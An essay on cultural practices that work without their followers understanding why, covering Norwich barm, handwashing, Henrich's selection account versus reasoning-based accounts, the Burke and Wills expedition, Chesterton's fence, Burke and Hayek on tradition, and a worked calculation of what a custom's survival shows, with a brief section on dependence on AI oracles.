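# Adaptive cultural traditions that work without their followers understanding why

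## What it means for a practice to work without being understood

Many traditional practices seem to benefit their followers for reasons the followers do not know. People grate and wash bitter cassava roots, which contain cyanide, or keep pregnant women from eating certain fish. When an outsider asks why, some give a false reason and some cite only custom. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how such practices arise, how well they work, and how far anyone should trust them.

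In 1468 or 1469 the mayor of Norwich issued an order about barm, the yeasty froth on fermenting ale, which people used to start their own brewing and baking. They called it "goddis good". By old custom, brewers gave it to anyone who asked, in return for bread, malt, eggs or anything else worth a farthing at most. The order, which the antiquary Robert Fitch printed in the nineteenth century, gives the reason for the custom, in modern spelling: "it cometh of the great grace of God". Some brewers had recently begun to charge a halfpenny or a penny. The mayor returned the price to a farthing, forbade brewers to refuse an honest request, and set a fine of three shillings and fourpence.

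The barm worked, although nobody in Norwich knew that it consisted of living cells that feed on sugar and give off alcohol and carbon dioxide. Biologists did not establish that yeast is alive until the 1830s. The mayor cited God's grace as a reason to keep barm cheap, not to explain fermentation, but he had no better explanation.

### Four things a person may know

It would be wrong to say that the brewers understood nothing. A person may know any of four things about a practice:

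1. That it works: people who do it get the result.
2. Which steps matter, and which ones a person could skip without loss.
3. What would happen if a step changed: more of this, less of that, a different material.
4. The mechanism that produces the result.

Norwich brewers plainly knew that barm works, though no one at the time could have known how. They, or the officials who watched them, also knew something about the steps in brewing. Later rules that Fitch copied out required the city's inspectors to ask whether brewers used musty or weevilled malt, or put their beer into dirty vessels.

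Nearly everyone knows that handwashing prevents illness, but people know much less about the steps. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, teaching communities to wash their hands cuts the number of people who get diarrhoea by 23 to 40%. In *The environmental cost of misinformation* (2013), Carrico, Spoden and colleagues surveyed 510 American adults, and about 69% believed that warmer water cleans hands better. As far as anyone has been able to measure, it does not. In the experiments the paper reviews, people washed with soap at temperatures from about 4 to 50°C, and the researchers found no significant difference in how many bacteria came off. Heat does kill bacteria, but *Salmonella* can live for more than ten minutes at 55°C, and water that hot causes deep second-degree burns in half a minute. Experts make the same mistake about hot water. In *Knowledge, attitudes, and self-reported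 practices (KAP) towards hand hygiene*, 76% of medical students and 79% of the public agreed that it should be used, and the researchers counted this as the correct answer.

People have to test a change to a step to learn what it does. In *Equivalent reduction of Escherichia coli by rinsing hands*, Kordasiewicz-Stingler, Reiter and colleagues (2024) had 15 volunteers dip their hands in a suspension of gut bacteria and then rinse them without soap. Ten seconds of rinsing cut the bacteria roughly 85-fold in water at 4°C and 100-fold at 40°C, while twenty seconds cut them roughly 170-fold and 245-fold. The differences between cold and warm water were small enough to be chance, though a study with so few volunteers could have missed a slight benefit of warmth. The extra ten seconds made a significant difference at both temperatures. Someone who rinses briefly under a hot tap is therefore focusing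 on temperature when duration matters more.

The CDC explains that the surfactants in soap lift grease and microbes off the skin, rubbing loosens more, and running water carries them away. Even specialists have not settled how long people should wash or how best to dry, partly because most studies count microbes rather than illnesses, and only a small share of microbes cause disease. Washing still works for a small child who does it because a parent insists and knows only that it keeps her well.

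One reason the rest of the list matters is that circumstances change. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, imagine an apprentice who watches adults wind sinew round an arrow shaft just below the stone tip. She assumes that the sinew holds the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting when the arrow hits. Her mistake does no harm while she has sinew. Then she moves to a place where she must use other materials and fits a copper ring, which grips the tip well, but the shaft splits at the first impact. O'Madagain and Tomasello connect this with Plato's traveller to Larissa, who can recover after losing the road if he knows that the town lies to the north, but not if he knows only which road to take. The apprentice is invented, and only history and fieldwork can show how often real people fail in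 this way.

Fieldworkers can at least test whether people know what a change to a practice would do by asking them. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, a foraging people of northern Tanzania. The anthropologists Jacob Harris and Brian Wood asked them, for instance, whether a bow with a stronger pull would shoot an arrow faster, slower or at the same speed. The men make powerful bows and rely on them for part of their living, but they only partly understood the cause and effect involved, and the older men knew no more than the younger ones.

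Interviews, though, can make people look more ignorant than they are at work. Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, point out that many skills rest on rules that practitioners do not explicitly know. A bow-maker who answers a question wrongly may still shave the wood in the right place. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, use a finer scale, with seven grades of causal thinking, to compare spears, bows and poisoned arrows.

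### Causal opacity, cultural evolution and adaptive practice

In Joseph Henrich's account, a practice is causally opaque to the extent that its followers cannot readily infer what each step is for, how it affects the other steps, or how important it is. Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, made this idea central to a chapter of his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame's teaching essay *How should people approach traditions?* includes long passages from the book.

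Henrich adds that skilled practitioners often do not know that a practice "does" anything. For example, cooks in hot countries use garlic and chilli because they like the taste, but he thinks the recipes spread because spices kill bacteria in meat. Other researchers dispute that explanation. If it is right, these cooks do not even know that the spices protect their health.

Whether a practice is opaque depends on who is looking at it. Most people who wash their hands, children included, could not explain why soap works, but a microbiologist largely can. Handwashing therefore differs from the use of barm in 1468, which nobody understood, because experts' knowledge can reach everyone else and correct the practice. German guidance used to require both hot and cold taps at medical handwashing stations, but the recent version asks only for water of drinking quality, according to *Equipping medical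 hand-washing stations with cold drinking-quality water*. Such corrections are uneven, and American food regulators still set a minimum of 85°F for handwashing in their 2022 code, according to *11 facts about handwashing you need to know*, a page from APHL, an association of public health laboratories.

Some practices fall between those two conditions. Ayurveda, a traditional medicine of India, recommends storing drinking water in copper vessels. In *Storing Drinking-water in Copper pots Kills Contaminating Diarrhoeagenic Bacteria*, Preethi Sudha, Ganesan and colleagues (2012) added six kinds of bacteria, including those that cause cholera and typhoid, to sterilised tap water and left it for 16 hours. They could grow nothing from the water in copper pots, while the bacteria survived in glass bottles. Copper ions appear to damage the bacterial membrane, but the researchers acknowledge that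 specialists do not completely understand how copper acts. There is even some doubt about whether a pot is enough. *Unexpectedly high antibacterial ability of water in copper pot* reports that a pot releases about 2 milligrams of copper per litre, too little to work well on common bacteria. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, which measured less than a tenth as much copper in water from which nothing grew.

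Cultural evolution is change in a population's beliefs and practices as some are copied and kept more often than others. Lewens, in *Cultural selection*, describes it as descent with modification, as in Darwin's account of species. People learn from others, alter what they learn a little, and pass it on. The definition applies whether people copy whoever is thriving or adopt an improvement that someone reached by reasoning. Cultural evolution does not necessarily improve practices. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the term "cumulative culture" for cases where practices improve over generations beyond what any one person could invent, and notes that populations can also lose useful skills. It treats as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

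A practice is adaptive if it improves the health, survival or reproduction of those who follow it, whatever they believe about it. A laboratory result alone can't establish this. Copper pots may kill bacteria in a laboratory, but Preethi Sudha and colleagues themselves wanted trials in real households. Until someone shows that families who use the pots are healthier, the custom is only a possible example of an adaptive practice.

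"Adaptive" describes a practice's effects and is not praise, though people tend to hear it that way. A practice can be adaptive even if it is cruel or the belief behind it is false. The University of Notre Dame essay makes this point against Henrich, arguing that a process that keeps whatever helps people survive and reproduce does not necessarily keep what is more moral, more truthful or more pleasant. It also cites John Stuart Mill, who held that someone who follows a tradition without knowing why holds "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Mill objected partly because such ignorance can be dangerous, and evidence about health and survival is relevant to that concern. But he also thought that a rational being ought to seek the reasons for what it does, and showing that a tradition works, as cassava detoxification does, does not answer that objection.

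### Oracles and the question in two parts

An oracle here is an AI system whose answers people can use but not understand. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that such a system would transform science and technology, but that scientists would not be content with it because they would also want to understand how it made its predictions.

People can often check an answer without knowing how it was produced. Few drivers know how a navigation program finds a route, but any of them can look at the map and see that it leads to the right town. It is harder when the user can assess an answer only by acting on it and seeing what happens. At best she then knows that the oracle's advice has worked before, but not which parts of it matter, what would happen if she changed them, or why it works. The Norwich households were in roughly the same position with their barm.

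Oracle dependence is relying on an oracle for answers that people need and could no longer work out or check unaided. Someone who asks a machine for a sum she could do on paper is not dependent in this sense, and neither is someone who asks one about chess openings for fun. The worry predates current AI systems. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes an earlier writer's remark that "what we know depends upon the output of machines" whose working nobody can follow. The same writer says people would accept this dependence because a model they cannot understand sometimes predicts far better than one they can.

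Some people find tradition reassuring when they consider relying on AI answers they can't explain, because they believe human beings have always lived by know-how they could not explain. Their argument assumes both that people can live by such know-how and that this carries over to answers from an AI. Someone could accept that generations of cassava-eaters have thrived on a recipe they could not explain, and still doubt that a machine's new answer deserves the same trust.

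Both parts also depend on what counts as a good outcome. Calling dependence on unexplained know-how "survivable" might mean that individuals who follow the practice live at least about as long and as healthily as they would otherwise. It might mean only that the society persists. A food that slowly crippled people after they had raised their children would do them terrible harm, but it might hardly affect how many villages were still standing a thousand years later. Archaeologists can often tell that a society lasted, but much less often how its members fared.

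Or "survivable" might mean that a society can still notice when a practice has stopped working, or never worked, and change it. People can be healthy and their society durable without this ability as long as conditions hold, just as the apprentice's arrows fly well until the sinew runs out. This is the most demanding of the three senses. It is probably also the most important for anyone thinking about oracle dependence, because people who can no longer check an answer may not find out it was wrong until it has caused harm.

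People can sometimes correct a failed practice without understanding it. A Norwich household whose barm had spoiled could buy more from a brewer for a farthing, and its next batch of bread would rise even though nobody knew what had gone wrong with the last. This worked only as long as someone else's barm was still good. If every batch in the city had failed at once, the brewers could have tried cleaner vessels and different malt, or sent to another town for barm, but they had no way to work out the cause.

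## Two accounts of where good unexplained practices come from

Nobody could have come to use barm by reasoning about yeast, and researchers disagree about how such practices usually arise. On the selection account, useful practices build up over generations because people copy whoever seems to be doing well, whether or not they understand what they are copying. On the insight account, people work out most useful practices by thinking about cause and effect, and then teach them to others.

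### How copying could produce good designs

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) set out the selection account. They argue that humans can live almost anywhere on land because they learn from one another far better than other animals do, and that no individual is clever enough to master a new habitat alone. They call this way of life the "cultural niche".

In one of their examples, a man notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. It is also thicker and less tapered, and its sinew is plaited differently. He copies all three features, although only the plaiting makes a difference. This is payoff-biased copying, which means copying whichever variant appears to have given others the best results. As long as bows with that plaiting generally shoot farther, the plaiting will spread, and copying useless features along with it only slows the process. Someone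 else may then combine the design of the best local bow-maker with the plaiting used by the best hunter in the next community. This could produce a better bow than any in the previous generation without anyone inventing anything.

New practices can come from a mix of deliberate problem-solving and accident, as in Boyd and colleagues' account of how hunters in West Greenland came to put keels on their kayaks. A hunter could paddle hard at his prey and throw a harpoon straight over the bow, but when he used a gun, the kayak veered off course before he could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to fix this by trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Some younger hunters copied him anyway. Their rudders were so crude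 that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and this happened to make the kayaks steady enough to shoot from. Over the next fifty years hunters refined the keel in small steps.

Small steps matter in this account because they are easier to find than large ones. Boyd and colleagues borrow the reasoning from R. A. Fisher's work on genetic adaptation. If a bow is decent but not perfect, about half of small random changes to its length, width or taper will improve it slightly, while a large random change will usually make it worse. Someone who inherits a good bow only has to tinker with it and can pass on the result, whereas an animal that cannot copy loses its improvements when it dies.

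Henrich also thinks that whole packages of customs spread because groups with better practices tend to do better than their neighbours. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2017), a review of his book, mentions one of his cases, in which an entire tribe gave up a lax way of keeping pigs for a more attentive one.

*The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) uses a model by Alan Rogers to explain why copying does not automatically make a population better adapted. In the model, a share *p* of the population copies and the rest learn for themselves, which lowers their fitness somewhat. Individual learners have the same fitness, *w*, whatever the others do. Copiers do better while they are rare, because nearly everyone they might copy has learned individually. As *p* rises, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date, and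 their fitness, *s*(*p*), falls. Copying spreads until *s*(*p*) = *w*. At that point the average fitness of the population, *p* × *s*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × *w*, equals *w*, the same as if nobody copied.

Supporters of the selection account therefore need to show that copying does more than save effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it could: people might learn for themselves when that is easy and reliable and copy otherwise, add small improvements to what they inherit, or compare several people and copy the most successful. The benefit of copying also depends on how fast the world changes. In the models that Henrich and McElreath review, learning from others helps most when conditions shift over tens or hundreds of generations. If conditions change every generation, there is little worth copying.

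### Bows and lost explorers

One argument for the selection account is that many traditional tools have too many interacting features for anyone to design from scratch. The Central Inuit needed powerful bows to kill caribou from a distance, but they had no yew or other springy hardwood, only driftwood, horn and antler, so they had to make their bows short. Adding wood makes a bow more powerful, but a thicker bow is under more stress when it bends, and a short bow bends more sharply, so a bow that is both short and thick may snap. Inuit bow-makers kept the limbs thin from front to back and made them wide near the centre. They curved the bow backwards, which let it store more energy. They also lashed a web of sinew along the back, the side that stretches, because wood and antler resist stretching less well than squeezing. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but Boyd and colleagues think that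 the Inuit had no glue that would work in the cold and damp.

One person is unlikely to have thought of all this, but whoever made each improvement could have understood it. A bow-maker whose bows kept cracking along the back might have added sinew there knowing why it would help. The complexity of the finished bow does not show whether its makers understood what they were doing. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich themselves point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than things made by animals with limited powers of thought.

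The other main argument is what Boyd and colleagues call "the lost European explorer experiment". In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed in search of the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd writes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the same region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik people to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and he and his crew survived.

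### Burke and Wills

Henrich and McElreath open their paper with another such case. In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition to cross Australia from south to north. That November he reached Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes in the desert interior, and left some men at a depot there. He went on with William Wills, John King and a man named Gray, taking camels, a horse and twelve weeks' food. They took eight weeks to reach the tidal swamps of the north coast. On the way back they ate their pack animals, and Gray died. When the other three reached the depot, the men there had recently gone, leaving only limited supplies. The three men set out for Mount Hopeless, 240 kilometres to the south, but their food ran out again and they had to live off the land.

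Burke's party could not work out how to trap birds or rats. The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, often gave them fish, but they never learned to catch any. Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), describes how local people caught fish by staking a finely woven net of plant fibre across a waterhole and leaving it overnight. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* adds that Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior, and rudely refused some of their gifts of food.

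The three men were soon living almost entirely on nardoo, a small fern with hard spore cases that the Yandruwandha ground into flour. They seemed to be eating enough but grew steadily weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness and being unable to move. He and Burke died. King found the Yandruwandha, who looked after him until a search party arrived in September 1861.

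The usual modern explanation is that nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). Too little thiamine causes beriberi, which weakens people and can kill them. Cooking destroys most enzymes of this kind, but the one in nardoo can survive high temperatures, according to the medical review *Wernicke's encephalopathy*. The Australian Native Plants Society says that Aboriginal people mixed the flour with a lot of water, which washed away or diluted the enzyme. If this explanation is right, the explorers copied the grinding and baking but left out the step that made nardoo safe, and that step is a good example of an opaque practice.

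The evidence for that last point is thin. The medical review itself calls it speculation that the men soaked their nardoo too briefly. Edwin Welch, a member of the search party, wrote in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek* that the local women sprinkled a little water on the flour as they ground it, and that people ate the paste raw. Another observer, quoted by Philip Clarke, watched people in south-west Queensland in the 1890s pound the spore cases, knead the flour into dough and bake it in ashes. Neither man mentions a long soak or a wash.

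Diet may have protected the Yandruwandha as much as preparation did. Welch thought nardoo was a poor food that did less harm when people ate it with other things, and Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* points to the vitamins in the Yandruwandha's varied diet. Two other members of the expedition, Lyons and McPherson, got lost late in 1860 and survived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day, though unlike Burke and Wills they had not first spent months crossing the continent. The diagnosis of beriberi is itself a later reconstruction. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* attributes the two men's deaths to malnutrition that beriberi accelerated, while the botanic gardens' guides say only that they "probably" died of beriberi.

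Burke and Wills certainly starved and may well have had beriberi, but nobody knows whether a missing step in the recipe was decisive. They plainly lacked a way to catch fish, but anyone who watches people haul in a net can see how it works. The story is good evidence that people depend on know-how they could not quickly invent, but much weaker evidence that those who have the know-how cannot explain it.

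A more general objection to arguments from lost explorers is that these men lacked time and local facts as well as inherited customs. Welch quotes an experienced bushman who wrote that nobody like himself would starve in a place full of fish, game, snakes and grubs. Welch agreed, but said King was too weak to hunt and was no bushman. Philip Clarke thinks Burke's mistake was to go north without Aboriginal companions, whom earlier explorers had routinely taken. Much of what such guides knew was particular facts, such as where to find water in a drought, which a newcomer could lack however well he reasoned.

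Boyd and colleagues have a better case for meeting this objection, because the people in it were locals who knew the area well. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The community no longer had kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears used for fishing. The survivors remembered these tools and could have used them, but they did not manage to make them again in about forty years, even as their numbers fell. They took the tools up again at once when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862. The case shows how hard it is for a small group to recover a lost skill, but not whether the people who developed the kayak understood what they were doing.

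### Working things out

In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) gives individual reasoning a much larger role. The idea of a cognitive niche comes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals take many generations to evolve defences against being eaten, such as poison, armour and speed. Humans can get round these defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, and Pinker includes removing poisons from plants as an example. He writes that people devise such methods "on the fly" and improve them by seeing what happens.

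He illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. They burn material from old termite nests at the entrance, because it gives off thick smoke, and seal the other exits when smoke rises from them. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. On one occasion they dug several holes and found nothing. One man tore down a vine, knotted the end, and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He then laid the same length of vine along the ground to show where to dig, and they found the armadillo there.

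The man with the vine clearly understood what he was doing. But he could see and hear the parts of his problem, and he would know within minutes whether his solution worked. People may do much worse when a food harms them slowly. Pinker also says that the hunters inherited some of their methods, so the example fits a mixture of the two accounts quite well.

Other researchers develop the insight account in different directions. The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud emphasise technical reasoning, the reasoning about how physical objects act on one another that people use to make or improve tools. They think people need it even to learn a technique from somebody else. Olivier Morin, an anthropologist, and Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argue that people are choosy about what they accept from others. If they are right, traditions last mainly because each generation sees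 some point in them. That point need not be the real benefit, as with the cooks who use garlic for its taste.

Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic* (2019), objects to using these stories as arguments against reasoning. Some Africans took up cassava without the traditional South American processing and suffered cyanide poisoning, and people cite this to show the danger of trusting reason over custom. Hoffman points out that this compares perhaps a day of untrained thinking with hundreds of years of trial and error, and that someone picked the case because reason would have trouble noticing the harm. He adds that nobody has shown the change was bad overall, since it saved labour and the crop may have kept people from starving. He is right that one such case cannot show that reasoning usually does worse than tradition, but someone deciding whether to drop a step from an inherited recipe may well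 have only a day's thought to go on.

Hoffman posted the same essay on the forum LessWrong as Benquo (2019), where a reader called DirectedEvolution suggested that people may have developed techniques such as arrow-making through deliberate experiment, then handed down the method without the reasons. An apprentice needs to know which wood to use, but not which seventeen kinds an ancestor tried and rejected. If this is common, a practice can be opaque to everyone who now follows it even though the people who developed it understood it. Interviews with people today, like those with the Hadza bow-makers, can't show what their ancestors knew.

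### Why good designs should spread

Clarke and Heyes accept that culture explains much of human success, but they argue that Henrich does not say clearly how. He describes the "cultural learning" that makes humans special as a sophisticated and active kind of learning from others. But young rats seek out a feeding adult and eat what it eats, which also seems active, and Henrich presumably would not count this as cultural learning. Many animals also copy the majority or successful individuals, as people do. Clarke and Heyes think this copying usually requires only ordinary attention and association.

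They also find four different processes in his book:

- People copy well-designed objects and methods more often than bad ones.
- Genes that suit an environment changed by culture become more common.
- Whole cultures attract followers or lose them.
- Groups of related people grow or die out, and their genes with them.

These can work against one another. For example, if a culture spreads by winning converts from other groups, its members will not share a distinctive set of genes, so its success will not favour the genes of any one group.

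Their most important question about the first of these processes is why people should copy good designs more often than bad ones. If people recognise good designs, human intelligence partly explains the success of these customs, and Henrich wants to explain that success without relying on intelligence. If they do not, there is no obvious reason for designs to improve. Customs might become more likely to be copied, like a catchy tune, without working any better.

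Clarke and Heyes suggest an answer on his behalf. People might copy those who are older, more successful or more respected, and such people might happen to have better tools. But older people probably have better tools because they have spent years improving them by trial and error, in which case much of the improvement comes from individual learning. Also, a tool that serves its user's purpose may not help her survive and have children. The contraceptive pill, for example, is very well designed, but it reduces the number of children people have.

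Henrich could reply with the example of the uncle's bow. The nephew has to see that one bow shoots farther than another, which takes some intelligence, but he doesn't have to know why. Of the four kinds of knowledge described earlier, he needs only the first. This reply works best where results are quick and easy to compare. An archer can test two bows in an afternoon, but a woman who avoids a fish during pregnancy waits months for the result and can't see how her baby would have turned out if she had eaten the fish.

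### Where the accounts differ

Both sides agree that people inherit far more know-how than any of them could invent, and that practices improve as each generation adds to what it received. Both also think reasoning plays some role. Boyd and colleagues accept that understanding helps people ignore irrelevant features, such as a bow's colour, and that people sometimes pass on explanations.

The two accounts differ over how well people understand the practices they follow. Boyd and colleagues expect that people often don't know why a design includes some feature or whether another design would be better. They cite anthropological studies in which older people seldom explain what they do and discourage children from asking. According to the insight account, somebody understood why the practice worked and usually taught the explanation along with the method.

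Supporters of the two accounts also disagree about whether a practice can keep improving when nobody understands it. Historical records rarely show what inventors were thinking, so some researchers instead run experiments in which each participant passes a design for a wheel or bow to the next.

Finally, the two accounts differ on how reliably copying picks out good practices. Boyd and colleagues think it is reliable enough to explain how humans came to live in the Arctic and the Australian desert. But they acknowledge that people who adopt customs without understanding them will also adopt harmful ones, unless the harm is obvious. If people are choosier than this, as Morin and Mercier think, they should reject more harmful customs, but they may also reject good ones whose benefits they cannot see.

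## Chesterton's fence and the case for keeping customs nobody can explain

The best-known advice on whether to keep an unexplained custom comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses to let him until he has thought about it and can say what its use is. At that point, the second reformer may let him destroy it.

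Chesterton's fence is the rule that nobody should abolish an institution before learning why people set it up. Chesterton argued that people build fences on purpose, so somebody must have thought the fence would do some good, and a reformer who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether it was a good one.

### What Chesterton asks of reformers

Chesterton would let reformers remove the fence if they know its history and conclude that its purpose was bad, has since become bad, or is no longer served. He thinks Joan of Arc had every right not to wear skirts, because she knew why women wore them.

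Chesterton treats two tests as one. He wants the reformer to know why someone put the fence up and also to see what use it is. According to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*, John F. Kennedy credited him in a 1945 notebook with a shorter version that requires only the first. But a custom's original reason can differ from its present use. Young hunters in West Greenland kept their kayak rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. A reformer who learned this would have thought it silly and raised the rudders, and the kayaks would have started to veer again. To remove a custom safely, people need to know what it does now, and the original reason is only a clue to that.

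Chesterton hardly considers what a reformer should do after looking hard for a custom's purpose and finding none. Later in the essay, he writes that people who do not see the use of the family "had much better preserve it". This is sensible advice for someone who has not yet looked for its use, but it is a much stronger claim if it means that a custom should stay even after a serious search has found no purpose.

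Chesterton's argument cannot support the stronger claim, because it depends on somebody having had a reason. That is safe to assume about a fence, but on the selection account many customs took shape without anyone intending the result. The man who copied his uncle's bow made his own thicker only because his uncle's was. Someone who looks for the reason behind such a feature may find none, even if the feature is useful. A defender of unexplained customs therefore has to show that they deserve some trust even if nobody ever had a good reason for them. Edmund Burke and Friedrich Hayek both tried to do this.

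### Burke and Hayek on trusting what has lasted

In 1782 William Pitt the Younger asked the House of Commons to look into how the country elected its members. Nearly empty old boroughs sent two members each, while large new cities sent none. Burke opposed any change in *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament*, which he never delivered. The reformers could have passed Chesterton's test, since they could see that the pattern was left over from history. Burke agreed that nobody had designed it. He argued that when a nation has long existed and flourished under a scheme of government, people should presume that scheme is better than any untried one. He wrote that individuals are foolish, and so are crowds in a hurry, but "the species is wise" when it has time.

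Eight years later Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* that institutions can't be judged quickly, because some of their effects appear only after a long time. A measure that does harm at first may turn out very well, and an attractive scheme may end badly. A country's prosperity may also depend on things that look trivial. Since understanding these effects takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, he thought people should be extremely cautious about pulling down an institution that has worked tolerably for ages. He believed that each person has only a small stock of reason and would do better to draw on what nations have learned over the ages.

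Burke also gives a reason to keep a custom after someone has discovered its purpose. People act on habit at once, even in an emergency, while someone who has only the argument may hesitate. For example, a tired parent who washes her hands out of habit does it without first reviewing the reasons. This is a good point about habits, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular habit is worth having. Burke accepted change if a serious grievance justified it, and he wanted any reform to fit the character of the existing institution.

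In *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Hayek explains how a species could be wise when none of its members are. His explanation is close to the selection account. People imitate institutions and habits that succeed, so the ones that survive may reflect more experience than any one person has. He does not assume that earlier generations were cleverer.

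Hayek concludes that people have to follow many rules without knowing the reasons for them, even when nothing important seems to depend on a rule in a particular case. One reason is that nobody can trace all the consequences of breaking a moral rule on a given occasion. Another is that many rules work only if nearly everyone keeps them, so a person who devises a better one gains little by following it alone. Hayek compares these rules to the ones people make for themselves, such as doing unpleasant jobs straight away. Someone who reconsiders that rule before each unpleasant job will get little done. He accepts that people should give up beliefs that turn out to be false, but he thinks that anyone who also gave up every unproven belief would lose much of what makes action successful.

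Some defenders of tradition have gone further and discouraged people from asking why customs exist. Hayek quotes the Roman jurist Neratius, who warned lawyers not to look into the reasons for their institutions, because many settled things would then collapse. Chesterton gives the opposite advice when he sends the reformer away to find the reason. Hayek is less strict than Neratius and says that people may discover what an institution does by analysing it.

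Hayek also requires that people be free to break a custom if they are willing to put up with disapproval, and that different groups be able to keep somewhat different rules, so that better ones can spread. If everyone has to obey the same rule, its faults may not come to light until the whole nation declines. He warns that a nation could destroy itself by following the teaching of its most saintly people. In *Why I am Not a Conservative*, he adds that he has little patience with people who reject well-supported findings because they dislike the consequences.

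*F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* discusses the common complaint that Hayek's view would commit people to submitting blindly to the result of any unplanned social process. His conditions largely answer this complaint, but they also narrow his argument. The argument applies best to customs that people could have dropped, but communities have enforced many of their oldest customs with punishments much worse than disapproval.

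### What survival is evidence of

Burke and Hayek both draw conclusions about a custom from its survival. A hypothetical example shows how strong this kind of inference can be. Suppose half of all unexplained customs do serious harm and the other half do none. A group that keeps a harmful custom has a 0.90 chance of lasting through each generation, compared with 0.99 for a group that keeps a harmless one. Twenty generations is about 500 years, the age Burke gave for the House of Commons. A group's chance of lasting that long is about 0.12 (0.90²⁰) with a harmful custom and about 0.82 (0.99²⁰) with a harmless one.

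If there are 1,000 groups of each kind at the start, about 122 with harmful customs and 818 with harmless ones are left after twenty generations. A visitor who comes across one of these 940 survivors has about a 13% chance (122 in 940) of having found a harmful custom. Her estimate has fallen from 50% to 13%, although she has learned nothing about what the custom does.

The answer depends a good deal on her initial estimate. Each generation multiplies the odds of harm by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11, whatever they were before. If the custom looked dangerous enough for her to start at an 80% chance of harm, twenty generations would lower her estimate only to about 37%.

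She has also learned very little about whether the custom is useful, because a pointless custom can last as long as a useful one. Suppose a useful custom raises a group's chance of lasting through a generation from 0.99 to 0.995. Someone who starts out thinking a custom is equally likely to be useful or pointless, and then learns that the group following it has lasted twenty generations, should put the chance that it is useful at only 53%. On these numbers, a long history is a good reason to think that a custom won't ruin those who follow it, but hardly any reason to think that it does them good. That may justify keeping a custom that is almost no burden to follow, but it is a poor reason to keep a burdensome one.

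The calculation also treats each group as if it had only one custom. Real groups have hundreds, and a group that farms and stores food well can survive despite having some bad ones.

### When the inference fails

The visitor's reasoning depends entirely on the gap between 0.90 and 0.99. If a harmful custom lowers a group's chance only to 0.98, her estimate that the custom is harmful is still 45% after twenty generations. If the harm does not affect the group's survival at all, her estimate stays at 50% however long the custom has lasted. A custom can cause pain, waste part of every harvest or shorten old age without putting the group in danger. Burke's example has the same weakness, because England could flourish for centuries with a bad distribution of seats, so its success was weak evidence that the distribution was good.

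Harm to people without power is especially likely to last, because those who could end it do not suffer from it. In 1782 the new cities had no members of Parliament who could vote to give them seats. Burke argued that they had lost nothing by this, and asked whether Warwick, which had seats, was any richer, happier or freer than Birmingham, which had none. This was a fair question, and a better argument than the age of the system, because it was about effects. But Burke sat for Malton, a small borough whose seats his patron controlled, so he was not well placed to notice what people in Birmingham were missing.

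A long record also counts for much less if conditions have changed. If the relevant conditions changed three generations ago, only those three generations are evidence about how the custom works now, so the visitor's estimate is about 43%. England's parliamentary seats stayed where they were while its population moved, so most of the five centuries of experience came from when people lived in different places. Parliament redistributed the seats in 1832.

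The same arithmetic applies to a new custom. If it began three generations ago, the visitor's estimate is also 43%, even if nobody alive remembers a time before it. Her estimate would fall to 5% only after 31 generations, or nearly 800 years. Anyone who defends a custom by its age should therefore check how old it actually is.

### Mill, Popper and the burden of proof

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against following custom because earlier people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, what suited them may not suit someone in a different situation. And even if a custom is good, someone who follows it only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging and choosing. Mill wanted people to try different ways of living so that others could see the results.

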